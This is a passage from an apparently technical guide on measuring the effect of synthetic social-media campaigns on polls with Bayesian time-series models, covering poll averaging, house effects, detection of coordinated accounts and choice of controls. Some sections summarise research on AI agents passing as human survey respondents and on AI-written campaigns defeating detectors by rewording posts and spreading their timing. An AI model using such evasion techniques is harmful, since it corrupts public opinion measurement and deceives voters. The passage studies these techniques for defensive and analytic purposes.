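| 105 (attacks begin) | 47% | 49.25% | 48.2% |
| 106 | 47% | 48.5% | 47.6% |
| 107 | 47% | 47.75% | 47% |
| 108 | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Averaging the last four weeks of polls turns a sudden drop into a month-long slide. If the analyst forecasts from the last pre-period average, the average estimated effect over the first four weeks is −1.9 points instead of −3. A centred average is worse because it uses later polls to estimate earlier weeks, which puts part of the drop before the attacks begin. The forecast then starts too low, and the estimate shrinks to about −1.4.

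More sophisticated trackers can have the same fault. Jackman's daily estimates use later polls, and even the election result, to estimate support on earlier days. That is sensible for a history of an election, but feeding those estimates into BSTS again means using post-period data to predict the post-period.

Averages also hide noise. One poll that is four points too low pulls a four-week average down by a point for four weeks in a row. A BSTS model fitted to that average would treat the dip as a real movement, because it has four successive low values and no information that they all contain the same poll.

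### Modelling the raw polls

The better approach is to give the model the individual polls, as Jackman did. For poll i, taken by firm j in week t:

yᵢ = μₜ + dⱼ + εᵢ

Here μₜ is true support, dⱼ is the firm's house effect and εᵢ is the poll's remaining error. The model doesn't have to guess the size of that error from the movement of the series, because most of it follows from the number of interviews, nᵢ:

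variance of εᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ + τ²

where pᵢ is the expected poll result. Jackman used only the sampling part, estimated from the poll's own result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues added τ², the extra scatter that comes from weighting and other differences in method. If τ² is zero, a poll of 2,000 people counts four times as much as a poll of 500.

The state-space form from the previous section can include each polling firm's lean as a hidden quantity that stays constant from week to week. Each poll has its own observation equation, which adds the firm's lean to the current level of support, so a week can have any number of polls. In a week without polls, the uncertainty about support grows by one more random step. The controls enter as before, and the forecast for each later poll uses that poll's sample size and its firm's lean.

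CausalImpact's standard model takes one number per period and estimates a single error variance for all periods, so this version needs a more general tool, such as Stan, the programming language for Bayesian statistics that the New Zealand model uses.

The interview dates also matter. Jackman assigned each poll to the midpoint of its fieldwork. This works when opinion drifts slowly, but if a firm interviews equal numbers on five days and the attacks start on the fourth, the poll will show only two fifths of any sudden drop. A daily model can treat such a poll as an average over its five days, or the analyst can leave it out.

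Polls alone can't separate house effects from the level of true support. If every firm's lean goes up by one point and true support goes down by one, the model fits the polls exactly as well. Jackman solved this with the election result, which nobody has during the race. An analyst can instead assume that the leans average out to zero. This may get the candidate's level of support wrong, but it shifts the counterfactual and the observed level equally, so the estimated effect doesn't change. But if a firm publishes its first poll after the attacks begin, a low reading could be its lean or the effect, so it provides very little information about the size of the initial drop.

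### Automated respondents

All of this assumes that respondents are people. As telephone response rates collapsed, pollsters largely moved to web panels, whose members usually answer for money. *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* (Swasey, 2026), a pollster's account of the change, describes online surveys as far easier to run but far harder to get right. They are also vulnerable to automated responses in a way that live telephone interviews are not.

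Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood warned that operators could also instruct such agents to push a result in one direction (Euronews, *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly*, 2025).

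That showed what an agent could do once someone had given it a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this is much easier than staying undetected in a panel, where an agent needs a believable account history and has to pass checks on devices and behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. The distinction between the two tasks is sound, though they have an interest in the answer because one of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

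The best measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people they watched in person, and kept the five that caught agents without flagging many humans. They then ran the survey on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 20% on Qualtrics' panel, 41% on Mechanical Turk and 2.4% of the verified humans. Some who failed may be people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and the samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform. Even so, the differences between platforms are large enough to matter. The suspect answers also affected a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to fill in surveys as significantly more ethical than the verified humans did, but the difference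 was no longer significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

A constant share of automated respondents would mostly dilute a real effect. If 10% of every sample consists of agents whose answers never change, a true two-point loss appears as 1.8 points. Contamination that begins with the campaign is a more serious problem because it can create a false effect. Suppose that from week 105 onwards, 40 of the 1,000 respondents in each poll are agents instructed to oppose the candidate. Her rating falls from 50% to 48% even though human opinion hasn't changed, and BSTS estimates a two-point effect on opinion.

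Zhang and colleagues consider undetected agents unlikely for now, partly because the one agent that passed every test it faced cost $6.23 per survey to run, for a payment of $1. That loss would deter someone who fills in surveys for a living, but not a government, which could produce 40 answers for about $250. Getting those 40 into the sample is harder. If a firm draws its respondents at random from 100,000 active panel members, the operator needs to control about 4,000 of them, though far fewer are needed on marketplaces where people choose their own surveys. Estimating the effect separately from online polls and live telephone polls is an obvious check, since agents in a web panel can only affect the online figures.

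### Invented polls

Making up the whole poll is easier still. In August 2026 a previously unknown firm, Median Strategies, admitted that it had done so. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild 2026, Axios) describes the firm's poll of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point. *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet 2026) reports that the firm had posted at least three such polls in three states.

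Wedgewood Polls lasted longer. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that The New York Times cited about 15 of its polls between June and October before removing them. The Times had questioned the firm about its staff, methods and funding before using its numbers. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne (50+1) had also vetted the firm and confirmed that one of the people behind it had worked in polling. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) recount in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that Wedgewood sent them raw survey data on 15 October and confessed five days later, after they asked it to comment on their investigation.

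A polling firm can invent a percentage without AI. Faking a file of a thousand individual answers that survives inspection is harder, and a language model might help with that. In a BSTS analysis, an invented series that roughly copies the real polls makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and one that drops when the attacks begin produces a false effect. Rerunning the analysis leaving out each polling firm in turn will show whether the result depends on one of them.

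A fake poll can also move opinion by persuading donors or voters that a candidate has no chance. If it does, the analyst should treat it as a separate event, as well as removing it from the data.

### Other measures of opinion

A daily tracking survey uses the same question and method every day, so its house effect is stable and it can date a change more precisely than scattered polls. It still measures support only among people who respond. Many trackers publish only a rolling average, which brings back the problem in the table, so an analyst needs the daily figures.

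A repeated panel comes closest to measuring persuasion, because it interviews the same people before and after. In 2012 the research organisation RAND ran a panel of 3,666 people, paid them two dollars an interview and got answers from about 80% of them each week. Gelman and colleagues compared the panel with Pew's polls, which had a response rate under 10%. Pew's polls showed Obama's share of the two-party vote falling from 55% to 48% around the first debate, while RAND's estimate never went below 51%.

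Panels also measure change more precisely. The difference between two fresh samples of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the same 1,000 people answer both times and 3% of them change sides, in either direction, the standard error of the net change is about 0.55 points. But members drop out, and regular questions about politics may make the rest unusually attentive to it. A panel also has to start before the campaign begins, and few state races have one.

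Prediction markets, where people bet on the result, give a price for every minute of the day. But the price measures how likely traders think a candidate is to win, not how much support she has. Suppose traders expect her to get 50% of a two-party vote, with a standard error of 3 points. Her chance of winning is 50%, and losing one point of support cuts it to 37%. If they expect her to get 56%, the same loss cuts her chance only from 98% to 95%. Traders also react to news of the campaign itself and to fake polls, and as Rothschild of Axios points out, the markets give people a financial reason to manipulate politics.

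Sentiment in social media posts is the worst substitute for polls, because the campaign writes some of the posts. If 500 of the 1,000 daily posts about a candidate are favourable and synthetic accounts add 200 hostile ones, the favourable share drops from 50% to 42% even if no voter reads them. Deleting the known fake accounts from the data still leaves the undetected ones, along with all the replies from real people who were arguing with the fake accounts.

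## Can the start and size of a campaign be measured?

A BSTS analysis needs the campaign's start date. Google's advertiser knew when its ads would start, but the people behind synthetic accounts hide their activity, so an analyst has to infer the date from the accounts investigators find.

### Finding the accounts

One synthetic account can look ordinary, so most detection methods look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, score each pair of accounts by how similar their retweets, hashtags and links are, giving rare items more weight. They then shuffle the items among all the accounts many times to estimate how often such a pair would be equally similar by chance.

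Without that comparison, busy accounts look suspicious just because they share so much. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, but fewer than 1% of the random comparisons were as similar for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the more active pair.

Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that platforms had exposed, mixed with ordinary accounts that posted about the same topics. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. It could score only accounts with enough activity to compare, which left out half of the 9,822 campaign accounts.

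Timing is another clue. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, measure how quickly one account acts on the same post, link or hashtag as another, and how often chance would produce gaps that short (the p-value). They also work out when a coordinated group is detectable at all. For a group that is small compared with the population, a standard fast test works only if

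average signal per pair > √n / (k − 1)

where n is the number of accounts, k is the size of the group, and the signal is zero for accounts that act independently. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs a signal of 1, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14. A group of 11 needs a signal of 10, or a p-value of about 0.00002. Checking every possible group could reveal weaker signals, but there are far too many groups to check.

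Iannucci and colleagues tried this on 26 exposed operations. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of the campaign's accounts that get flagged. The best median was 0.62, for accounts reposting the same posts, and the median across all kinds of behaviour was 0.40. These scores overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers gave the method the number of accounts to look for. It also found a tightly connected group in almost every dataset, whether or not that group was the operation, so a suspicious cluster is weak evidence that a campaign exists.

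In *Using Causality to Infer Coordinated Attacks in Social Media*, Manchanayaka, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) did better on a single famous case, the accounts of the Russian Internet Research Agency. They used convergent cross mapping, which tests whether one account's past activity contains enough information about another's to suggest that one drives the other. Their best F1 score was 75.3%. If false alarms and misses were equally common, about one flagged account in four would not belong to the campaign, and the method would miss about one campaign account in four.

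### When AI writes the posts

Many earlier campaigns were easy to spot because their messages were repetitive. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found similar patterns in campaigns on several continents, and attributed them to paid workers having little reason to vary their messages. A language model can vary them at almost no cost. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem by using how accounts behave instead of what they write, and separated Russian trolls from ordinary users with an AUC of 91%. But they tested the method on accounts run by people, and AI agents can now run the whole account.

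The best recent test of AI-written campaigns is *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), which planted them in real data from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. A typical campaign had ten fake channels, each publishing ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed a fictional story.

| What the detector looks for | AUC for a careless campaign | AUC after a simple change |
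|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 if each channel rewords the story |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About chance if the posts contain no link |
| Similar meaning, in any wording | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 with one vague story post a day |

Comparing meanings is clearly the best of these methods, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But despite an AUC of 0.87, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels in the quiet campaigns was fake, because some real channels repeat the same news agencies and resemble each other even more than the fake ones do. Catching 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case also meant flagging about 17% of the real ones, including 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels but none of the Israeli ones. An analyst who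 measured the campaign by counting flagged posts would partly be measuring how much one political side posted.

Detectors can also look for signs of AI in the text itself. People are barely better than guessing at this, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026). Software can do better when the model that wrote the text is known. A simple classifier distinguished Antonakaki and Ioannidis's AI-written posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. But *When Detection Fails* (2025) makes the reasonable assumption that operators will train a model to imitate real posts and keep it private.

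A detector that is unreliable for a single post can still be informative about thousands of posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in PLOS ONE, Grimme (2026) used GPT to write messages, hid them in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text, performed best. Grimme then combined its classifications by time, user and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

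Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI posts but also 10% of human ones. On a day with 1,000 human posts, it will flag about 100, give or take 10. A campaign that adds 100 AI posts raises the expected number to 170, which is far too large a rise to be chance, but one that adds only 10 raises it to 107, which could easily be chance. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from the University of Münster, likewise found that unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign as long as it spreads a large amount of artificial content at once.

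Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This is a good reason to suspect campaigns, but it does not show when one began. Nobody has a list of the fake accounts in that data to check the result against, and ordinary users were also starting to write posts with AI.

That habit could make detection even harder. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran their campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where AI wrote all the posts, every detector failed. Posts from channels outside the campaign were about 40 times more alike than posts from real channels, so the campaign no longer stood out.

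### Choosing a start date

Even a complete list of accounts may not show clearly when a campaign started. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, by Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, describes a network of more than 550 fake accounts, run mostly from West Africa, that promoted far-right content around the Dutch election of October 2025. In late March 2026, investigators noticed the same network boosting supporters of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, before the country's April election. The Hungarian campaign could have started when the accounts were created, when they first turned to Hungary, or in between. The accounts' main activity in Hungary was following people, apparently to make X recommend those people more widely, and a list of followers does not show when each one arrived.

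Investigators usually notice a campaign after it has begun, so they may date its start too late. The model then treats some campaign weeks as normal. Suppose the accounts lower the invented candidate's support by two points on the day they start, and her support stays at that level. With the variances used earlier, each new poll closes 27% of the remaining gap between the model's estimate and her new level of support. The table leaves out sampling error.

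| Weeks by which the date is late | Share of the loss the model has already absorbed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 points |
| 1 | 27% | −1.5 points |
| 2 | 47% | −1.1 points |
| 4 | 72% | −0.6 points |
| 8 | 92% | −0.2 points |

A month's delay therefore hides most of the damage. A model with a slope can even make the campaign appear to have helped her, if it projects the drop forward as a continuing decline and her support then holds steady.

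Dating the start too early is a milder mistake. If the post-period begins four weeks before the campaign does, an eight-week average includes four weeks with no effect, and a two-point loss is averaged down to one point. But the weekly estimates will still show when the drop happened. An analyst who is unsure of the date can end the pre-period at the earliest plausible start and begin measuring the effect at the latest one. This makes the forecast longer and the estimate less precise. With a four-week gap and no controls, the margin on the eight-week average grows from ±2.6 points to ±3.3.

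A gradual campaign has no clear start. If the accounts lower the candidate's support by a quarter of a point each week for eight weeks, each week's loss is only half the size of her usual random weekly change. By the fourth week she has lost one point, and a model fitted to the data up to then would include about half of that loss in its estimate of ordinary drift. The analyst would then estimate an average loss of 1.1 points over the next four weeks, when the true average is 1.6.

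The start date of a campaign has to come from evidence about the accounts, and the analyst should write it down before looking at the polls. An analyst who instead looks for a sudden fall in the polls and then checks which accounts were active that week is practically guaranteed a finding. The forecast for each new poll has a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so even without a campaign, the worst of 52 weekly polls will typically be about four points below its forecast, and there is a 73% chance that at least one will fall below its 95% range. Detectors also find suspicious clusters almost everywhere, so the analyst will probably find some accounts to blame.

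### Choosing an end date

End dates can be wrong too. In October 2026, widely shared posts on X claimed that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian accounts in Western political communities. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that the chart most often cited as proof measured web crawlers, mostly the software that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine. Communities around the German party AfD published 40,365 posts on 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published a week earlier. Their post count had recently changed by as much as 38% from one Sunday to the next. An analyst who believed the claim would have set a precise end date based on a shutdown that isn't visible in the data.

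Real takedowns are often incomplete. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement and tracked how the platforms responded. After five weeks, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts the researchers identified, and TikTok only 4%. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the accounts but left about 70% of the fake engagement in place. Posts can also keep influencing people after the accounts that wrote them are gone.

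### How much of the campaign reached voters

An analyst can use BSTS to estimate a campaign's total effect without knowing the campaign's size. But to compare campaigns or judge whether an estimate is plausible, the analyst needs to know the dose, meaning how much of the campaign real voters saw. A low dose can rule out a large effect. If no more than 20,000 of a state's 5 million voters saw the posts, the posts cannot have directly lowered the candidate's support by more than 0.4 percentage points, even if the model's estimate is larger.

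Public engagement figures are a poor measure of dose because anyone can buy them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €252 for more than 100,000 units of engagement from 30,011 fake accounts, including 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, all on 126 posts they had made up for the purpose. An analyst who saw only the totals could conclude that the posts were popular, although none of the purchased engagement reflected a person's interest.

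In a separate test, researchers ran advertisements from accounts they had bought. For €130, the ads received 206,234 views and 200 likes. Many of those views may have been real, since the platforms distributed the ads. The researchers then bought 17,442 comments on the same ads for another €121, so the number of comments could not be used to estimate how many people had seen the ads.

Real views also don't count if the viewers cannot vote in the election. One of the Hungarian accounts that Voltsichina and van der Noordaa examined had 6,461 followers. About half looked like American supporters of Donald Trump, and only 744 were identifiably Hungarian. The follower count greatly overstates the account's Hungarian following, but the account may also have reached Hungarians who never followed it if its fake followers led X to recommend it. Only the platform can see how many users in Hungary saw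 each post. It also records when they saw it, whereas a public view count read months later doesn't show which week the views came in.

Undetected accounts make a campaign look smaller than it was, but they don't necessarily bias the estimate of its total effect. If they started at the same time as the accounts that investigators found, the polls reflect all of them, and so does the BSTS estimate. Dividing that estimate by the number of known accounts, however, overstates the effect of each one. If investigators found 40% of a campaign's accounts, and all the accounts were equally influential, each would appear to have 2.5 times its real effect.

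The opposite error is to count posts by people whom the campaign has persuaded as part of the dose, which mixes up the campaign with its results. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, innocent channels that saw the campaign's story began to retell it in their own words. In each run of one campaign, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged about 65 innocent channels, 11 of which were retelling the story.

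Some analysts might enter the weekly dose into the model as a regressor, to see whether support falls more in weeks with more exposure. Random errors in the dose then shrink the estimated effect:

estimated effect per view = true effect × variance of true dose / (variance of true dose + variance of error)

If the errors in measuring the dose vary as much as the dose itself, the estimated effect is half the true effect. Errors that follow the news are worse, because they can push the estimate in either direction. For example, a scandal lowers a candidate's support and also makes real users post similar things at the same time, which looks like coordination.

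### The campaign, its coordination and its AI

If the analyst has the right date, a good measure of dose and accurate polls, BSTS would estimate the effect of the whole campaign. The effects of coordination and of AI are separate questions that each need their own counterfactual, so it would be a mistake to describe the result as either one.

| Effect of | What actually happened, compared with |
|---|---|
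| The whole campaign | The same weeks with none of its posts |
| Its coordination | The same posts from people acting independently |
| Its use of AI | The same operators pursuing the same aims without AI |

Coordination might matter because it can create a synthetic consensus. But the posts and the coordination usually begin together, so polls from before and after that date cannot separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by showing some people messages from accounts that push them together, and showing others the same messages scattered among unrelated posts. Deciding which real posts count as coordinated is also hard. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses the difference between deliberate coordination and collective behaviour that emerges on its own, and cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns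 of a real campaign without direct human control.

To measure the effect of using AI, the analyst first has to decide whether to hold the budget or the number of posts fixed. Suppose a budget pays for either 100 human-written posts a day or 1,000 AI-written ones. If the budget is fixed, the effect of AI includes the effect of 900 extra posts a day. If the number of posts is fixed, AI changes only what they say and how well they suit their readers. AI could therefore make a campaign much more effective without changing how persuasive each post is.

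The most useful real case would be a campaign that had run for a long time with human writers and then switched to AI. The analyst could treat the switch as the intervention and the human-run months as the pre-period. This requires evidence of when the operators changed their tools. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), which tries to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its content, is the kind of study that might help provide it. The operators would also have to keep their targets and budget the same, which seems unlikely just before an election. The effect of the switch would also be smaller than the effect of the whole campaign. If the campaign lowers a candidate's support by two points and AI accounts for a quarter of that, the analyst is trying to detect a half-point effect with a margin of ±2.6 points.

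## Which series can serve as controls?

BSTS can adjust for a national swing only if some series reflects the swing but not the campaign. A control series must therefore have tracked the outcome before the campaign, be unaffected by the campaign, and respond to other events in the same way as the outcome. If an event affects the outcome more than the controls, the estimate includes the difference, as *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) shows for synthetic control.

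With a spike-and-slab prior, the model selects control series only by how well they tracked the outcome. Google's guide to CausalImpact leaves users to judge the other two requirements.

Even a control that tracks the outcome well may do so by chance. Two series that drift independently often seem to move together for long stretches, and correlations beyond ±0.5 are common between pure random walks. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) calls the resulting mistake "spurious donor matching". The model uses the controls to fit drift that belongs to the outcome alone, and nothing ties them to that drift later. BSTS offers some protection because its local level can absorb the drift, but CausalImpact's default lets the level move so little that the controls must account for nearly all of the outcome's movement. It is safer to include a series only if there is a reason for it to move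 with the outcome, such as a shared party or economy.

Sampling error in the controls shrinks their coefficients, just as errors in measuring the dose do. Suppose the neighbouring candidate's polls have a variance of 6.25, of which 2.5 is sampling error. In an ordinary regression, her coefficient shrinks to (6.25 − 2.5) / 6.25, or 60% of its true size. If the two candidates' support moves point for point, and petrol prices lower both by two points, the model predicts a fall of only 1.2 points, and the other 0.8 is wrongly attributed to the synthetic accounts. Averaging polls from ten similar states would cut the sampling variance to 0.25, and the coefficient would then be about 94% of its true size.

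*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024) offers another remedy, which uses series that the analyst has rejected as controls. The rejected series' pre-period values help separate the movement that the series share from the noise in each. The method doesn't use their post-period values, so it doesn't matter if the campaign affected them.

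### When the campaign reaches a control

Spillover biases the estimate by an amount that is easy to work out. Let τ be the campaign's effect on the outcome, γ its effect on the control, and β the control's coefficient. The campaign changes the control by γ, so the model's prediction for the outcome changes by βγ, although the true counterfactual stays where it was. Subtracting this prediction from the actual outcome gives

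estimated effect = τ − βγ

Suppose a campaign of supportive posts raises a candidate's support by 1.0 point. Voters in the neighbouring state see some of the posts too, and her party's candidate there gains 0.5 points. If the model uses that second candidate's support as a control, with a coefficient of 0.8, the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, which is two fifths too low.

| What the campaign does | True effect | Effect on control | Coefficient | Estimate |
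|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also helps the party's candidate next door | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Hurts the party's candidate next door | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| Helps only the candidate next door | 0 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Takes votes from the rival, whose share is the control | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1 | 0 |

The rival's share, in the last row, is the most dangerous choice because it looks like a perfect control. In a race with two candidates and no undecided voters, the shares sum to 100%, so one always falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Their sampling errors are also equal and opposite, since both figures come from the same respondents. With a spike-and-slab prior, the model would almost always include the rival's share and would estimate no effect for any campaign, however effective.

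Undecided voters reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose an attack lowers a candidate's share by two points, with one point going to her rival and one to "don't know". If the rival's coefficient is −0.8, the estimated effect is −2 + 0.8 = −1.2 points. Adding the undecided share as a second control would restore the full problem, because the two controls together would again determine her share exactly.

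O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee showed the same problem in two well-known datasets, on the cost of German reunification and on California's tobacco tax. They gave each dataset an artificial control, which was a noisy copy of the data from the place that had received the intervention. The copy fitted so well that it got a large weight, which pulled the estimated effects much closer to zero.

### The usual candidates

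Support for the same party in regions the campaign did not target is usually the best control, because it responds to the economy and national politics in much the same way as support in the targeted regions. However, the campaign can still affect it, because posts cross state borders and an attack on one candidate may damage the whole party. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of a United States advertising campaign that spills over into Canada, which would make the ads look less effective than they were. They also point out that a nationwide campaign leaves no untouched region in the country.

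Other countries could then replace regions as controls, but their voters react to their own economies and scandals. They may also have been exposed to the campaign, since the network that promoted far-right content before the Dutch election later turned to Hungary. CausalImpact accepts gaps in the outcome but not in the controls, so if a state has a poll only every third week, the analyst has to fill in the missing values or drop the state.

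People who don't use the platform are useful as controls because they live in the same state as the users. The newspaper story about the candidate's hidden debt would reach both groups, so non-users could help account for local events that no other state reflects. However, they tend to be older and may react differently to the same story. They can also hear the campaign's claims from friends or on television. Polls also include few of them, and if 300 of a poll's 1,000 respondents don't use the platform, the estimate of their support for the candidate has a standard error of 2.9 points.

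Ratings of politicians the accounts don't target are easy to find in the same polls. If Democrats briefly stop answering pollsters, support for every Democrat in the poll falls, so another Democrat's rating can correct for the change in who responds. But attacks on a governor could also lower the rating of her party's senator, which would hide part of the effect, or make the senator look better by comparison, which would exaggerate it. Opinions on untargeted issues have the same weakness. For instance, a campaign against military aid to an ally may also change opinions of the alliance.

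Economic confidence is less likely to respond to posts about a candidate's character, but it poorly predicts support for one person and doesn't capture non-economic influences. Americans also tend to rate the economy more highly when their own party holds the presidency, so a campaign claiming that the government has ruined the country could lower both series.

Search volumes worked well as controls for Google's advertiser. Brodersen and colleagues argue that a single company is unlikely to affect searches for its whole industry. The political equivalent would be searches about petrol prices or unemployment, which are fairly safe from spillover but reflect only a small part of what influences voters. Searches for the candidate's name would be a bad choice, because people look up accusations they have just read.

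### A case from online activism

*Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (Gomes Ribeiro, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is an example of how researchers make these choices in practice. It examines activists who used Twitter to ask companies to remove their advertisements from outlets that spread false information. Between May and September 2020 the activists targeted three outlets, and 84% of their 192 initial requests eventually got a satisfactory answer. The researchers used CausalImpact to test whether the outlets also lost attention, measured by Google searches for their names and engagement with their tweets.

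For controls they collected 22 outlets that the activists had not targeted. They started with the five sites whose audiences overlapped most with each target's, according to the web-traffic service Alexa, and added news sites from Brazil's 50 most popular websites, along with sites similar to those. They removed outlets with ambiguous names, which would have distorted the search figures. (Their published list names one outlet twice, so the true number may be 21.)

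The controls mattered a great deal here because the campaigns coincided with the first wave of Covid-19, when internet use rose sharply. Searches increased for the targeted outlets and for many of the others. Without controls, the analysis could have attributed the targeted outlets' increase to the campaigns.

Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 25 weeks before each campaign with the 25 weeks after and found no significant change in engagement or searches for any outlet. But the estimated changes in engagement were +29%, −36% and −32%, and those in searches ranged from −13% to +36%. Since even an estimated loss of a third was not significant, the analysis could easily have missed a large effect.

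The choice of controls is also open to question. Outlets with overlapping audiences are likely to respond to the same news, but spillover between them is also likely. The analysis overstated a target's loss if the target's readers moved to a control outlet, and understated it if the control lost readers too. One control, Terça Livre, became a target later, when the activists moved on to YouTube channels. This may have happened while at least one of the 25-week post-periods was still running, and Brodersen and colleagues' method is valid only until a control receives the intervention.

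### Modelling competitors together

If a campaign is bound to affect the rival, the analyst can treat the rival's support as a second outcome. Menchetti and Bojinov (2021) took this approach in *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products*. In October 2018, the Florence branch of an Italian supermarket chain permanently cut the prices of 707 store-brand products. The study covered ten of these, all cookies, with price cuts of 3.5% to 23.2%. Each had a direct competitor that was almost identical except for the brand, so the price cut could be expected to reduce the competitor's sales.

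Their multivariate BSTS gives each product in a pair its own level, seasonal pattern and coefficients, and allows the two products' random movements to be correlated. It forecasts both products as if no price had changed, without using either as a control for the other in the post-period, so the bias in the table above cannot arise.

The method needs several assumptions. A price cut can affect the other product in its pair but must not affect other pairs, which Menchetti and Bojinov call partial interference. Customers must not have changed their behaviour before the cut, which is plausible because the chain didn't advertise it in advance. The cut must also not affect the control series. Menchetti and Bojinov chose the ten best matches from 260 series of wine sales as controls, since cheaper cookies are unlikely to change how much wine people buy. Prices also help to predict sales, but the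 actual price was the intervention itself, so they held each price at its last value before the cut.

In the first month, sales rose significantly for three of the ten store brands, and no competitor showed a significant change. After three and six months, no brand in either group showed a significant change. In one pair, the store brand sold an estimated 12.4 more units an hour in the first month (interval 1.4 to 23.6), while the estimate for its competitor was almost exactly zero. By six months, the store brand's interval had widened to between −22 and +33.

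The competitors may also have responded to the price cut. Nine of the ten had a temporary promotion at about the same time, which may explain why they didn't lose sales. Candidates can likewise answer an attack with advertisements, and the estimate then combines the effects of the attack and the advertisements.

Menchetti and Bojinov also tried a simpler method, running ordinary BSTS on the products' total sales. This showed a significant rise in the first month for store brands and competitors combined. They call that result misleading because the separate analysis found no significant effect on the competitors. Their criticism is too strong, since the interval for the average effect on competitors ran from −35 to +106 units an hour, so a large gain is still possible. In an election, adding the vote shares together would be pointless because they always total 100%.

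In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time when the model was correct, but only 82% to 89% of the time when it lacked a trend. The correct model rarely detected changes of 10% or less.

For an election, the candidates in one race replace the pair of products, and support for their parties in other states replaces wine as the control. The joint model is useful when there are at least three possible answers, such as the candidate, her rival and undecided. It could show, for example, that an attack lowered her support by two points but raised her rival's by only half a point, which would suggest that it discouraged her supporters more than it converted them. With only two answers, the second series adds no information, and the analyst should model one share using controls from outside the race.

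### Correcting for an affected control

Sometimes the best control is one that the campaign probably touched. Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep such a series and remove the spillover by algebra. They estimate the effect on the target with the suspect series as a control, then estimate the effect on the suspect series with the target as a control. Each estimate contains a known fraction of the other effect, so two equations yield the two unknowns:

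corrected effect = (estimate for target + w × estimate for control) / (1 − w × l)

Here w is the control's weight in the target's forecast and l is the target's weight in the control's forecast. In the example of the friendly posts, the true effects were 1.0 point for the target and 0.5 points for the neighbouring candidate, w was 0.8 and the estimate for the target was 0.6. Suppose l is 0.5. The estimate for the neighbouring candidate is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0, so the posts appear to have had no effect on her. The correction gives (0.6 + 0.8 × 0) / (1 − 0.4) = 1.0, which is the true effect for the target.

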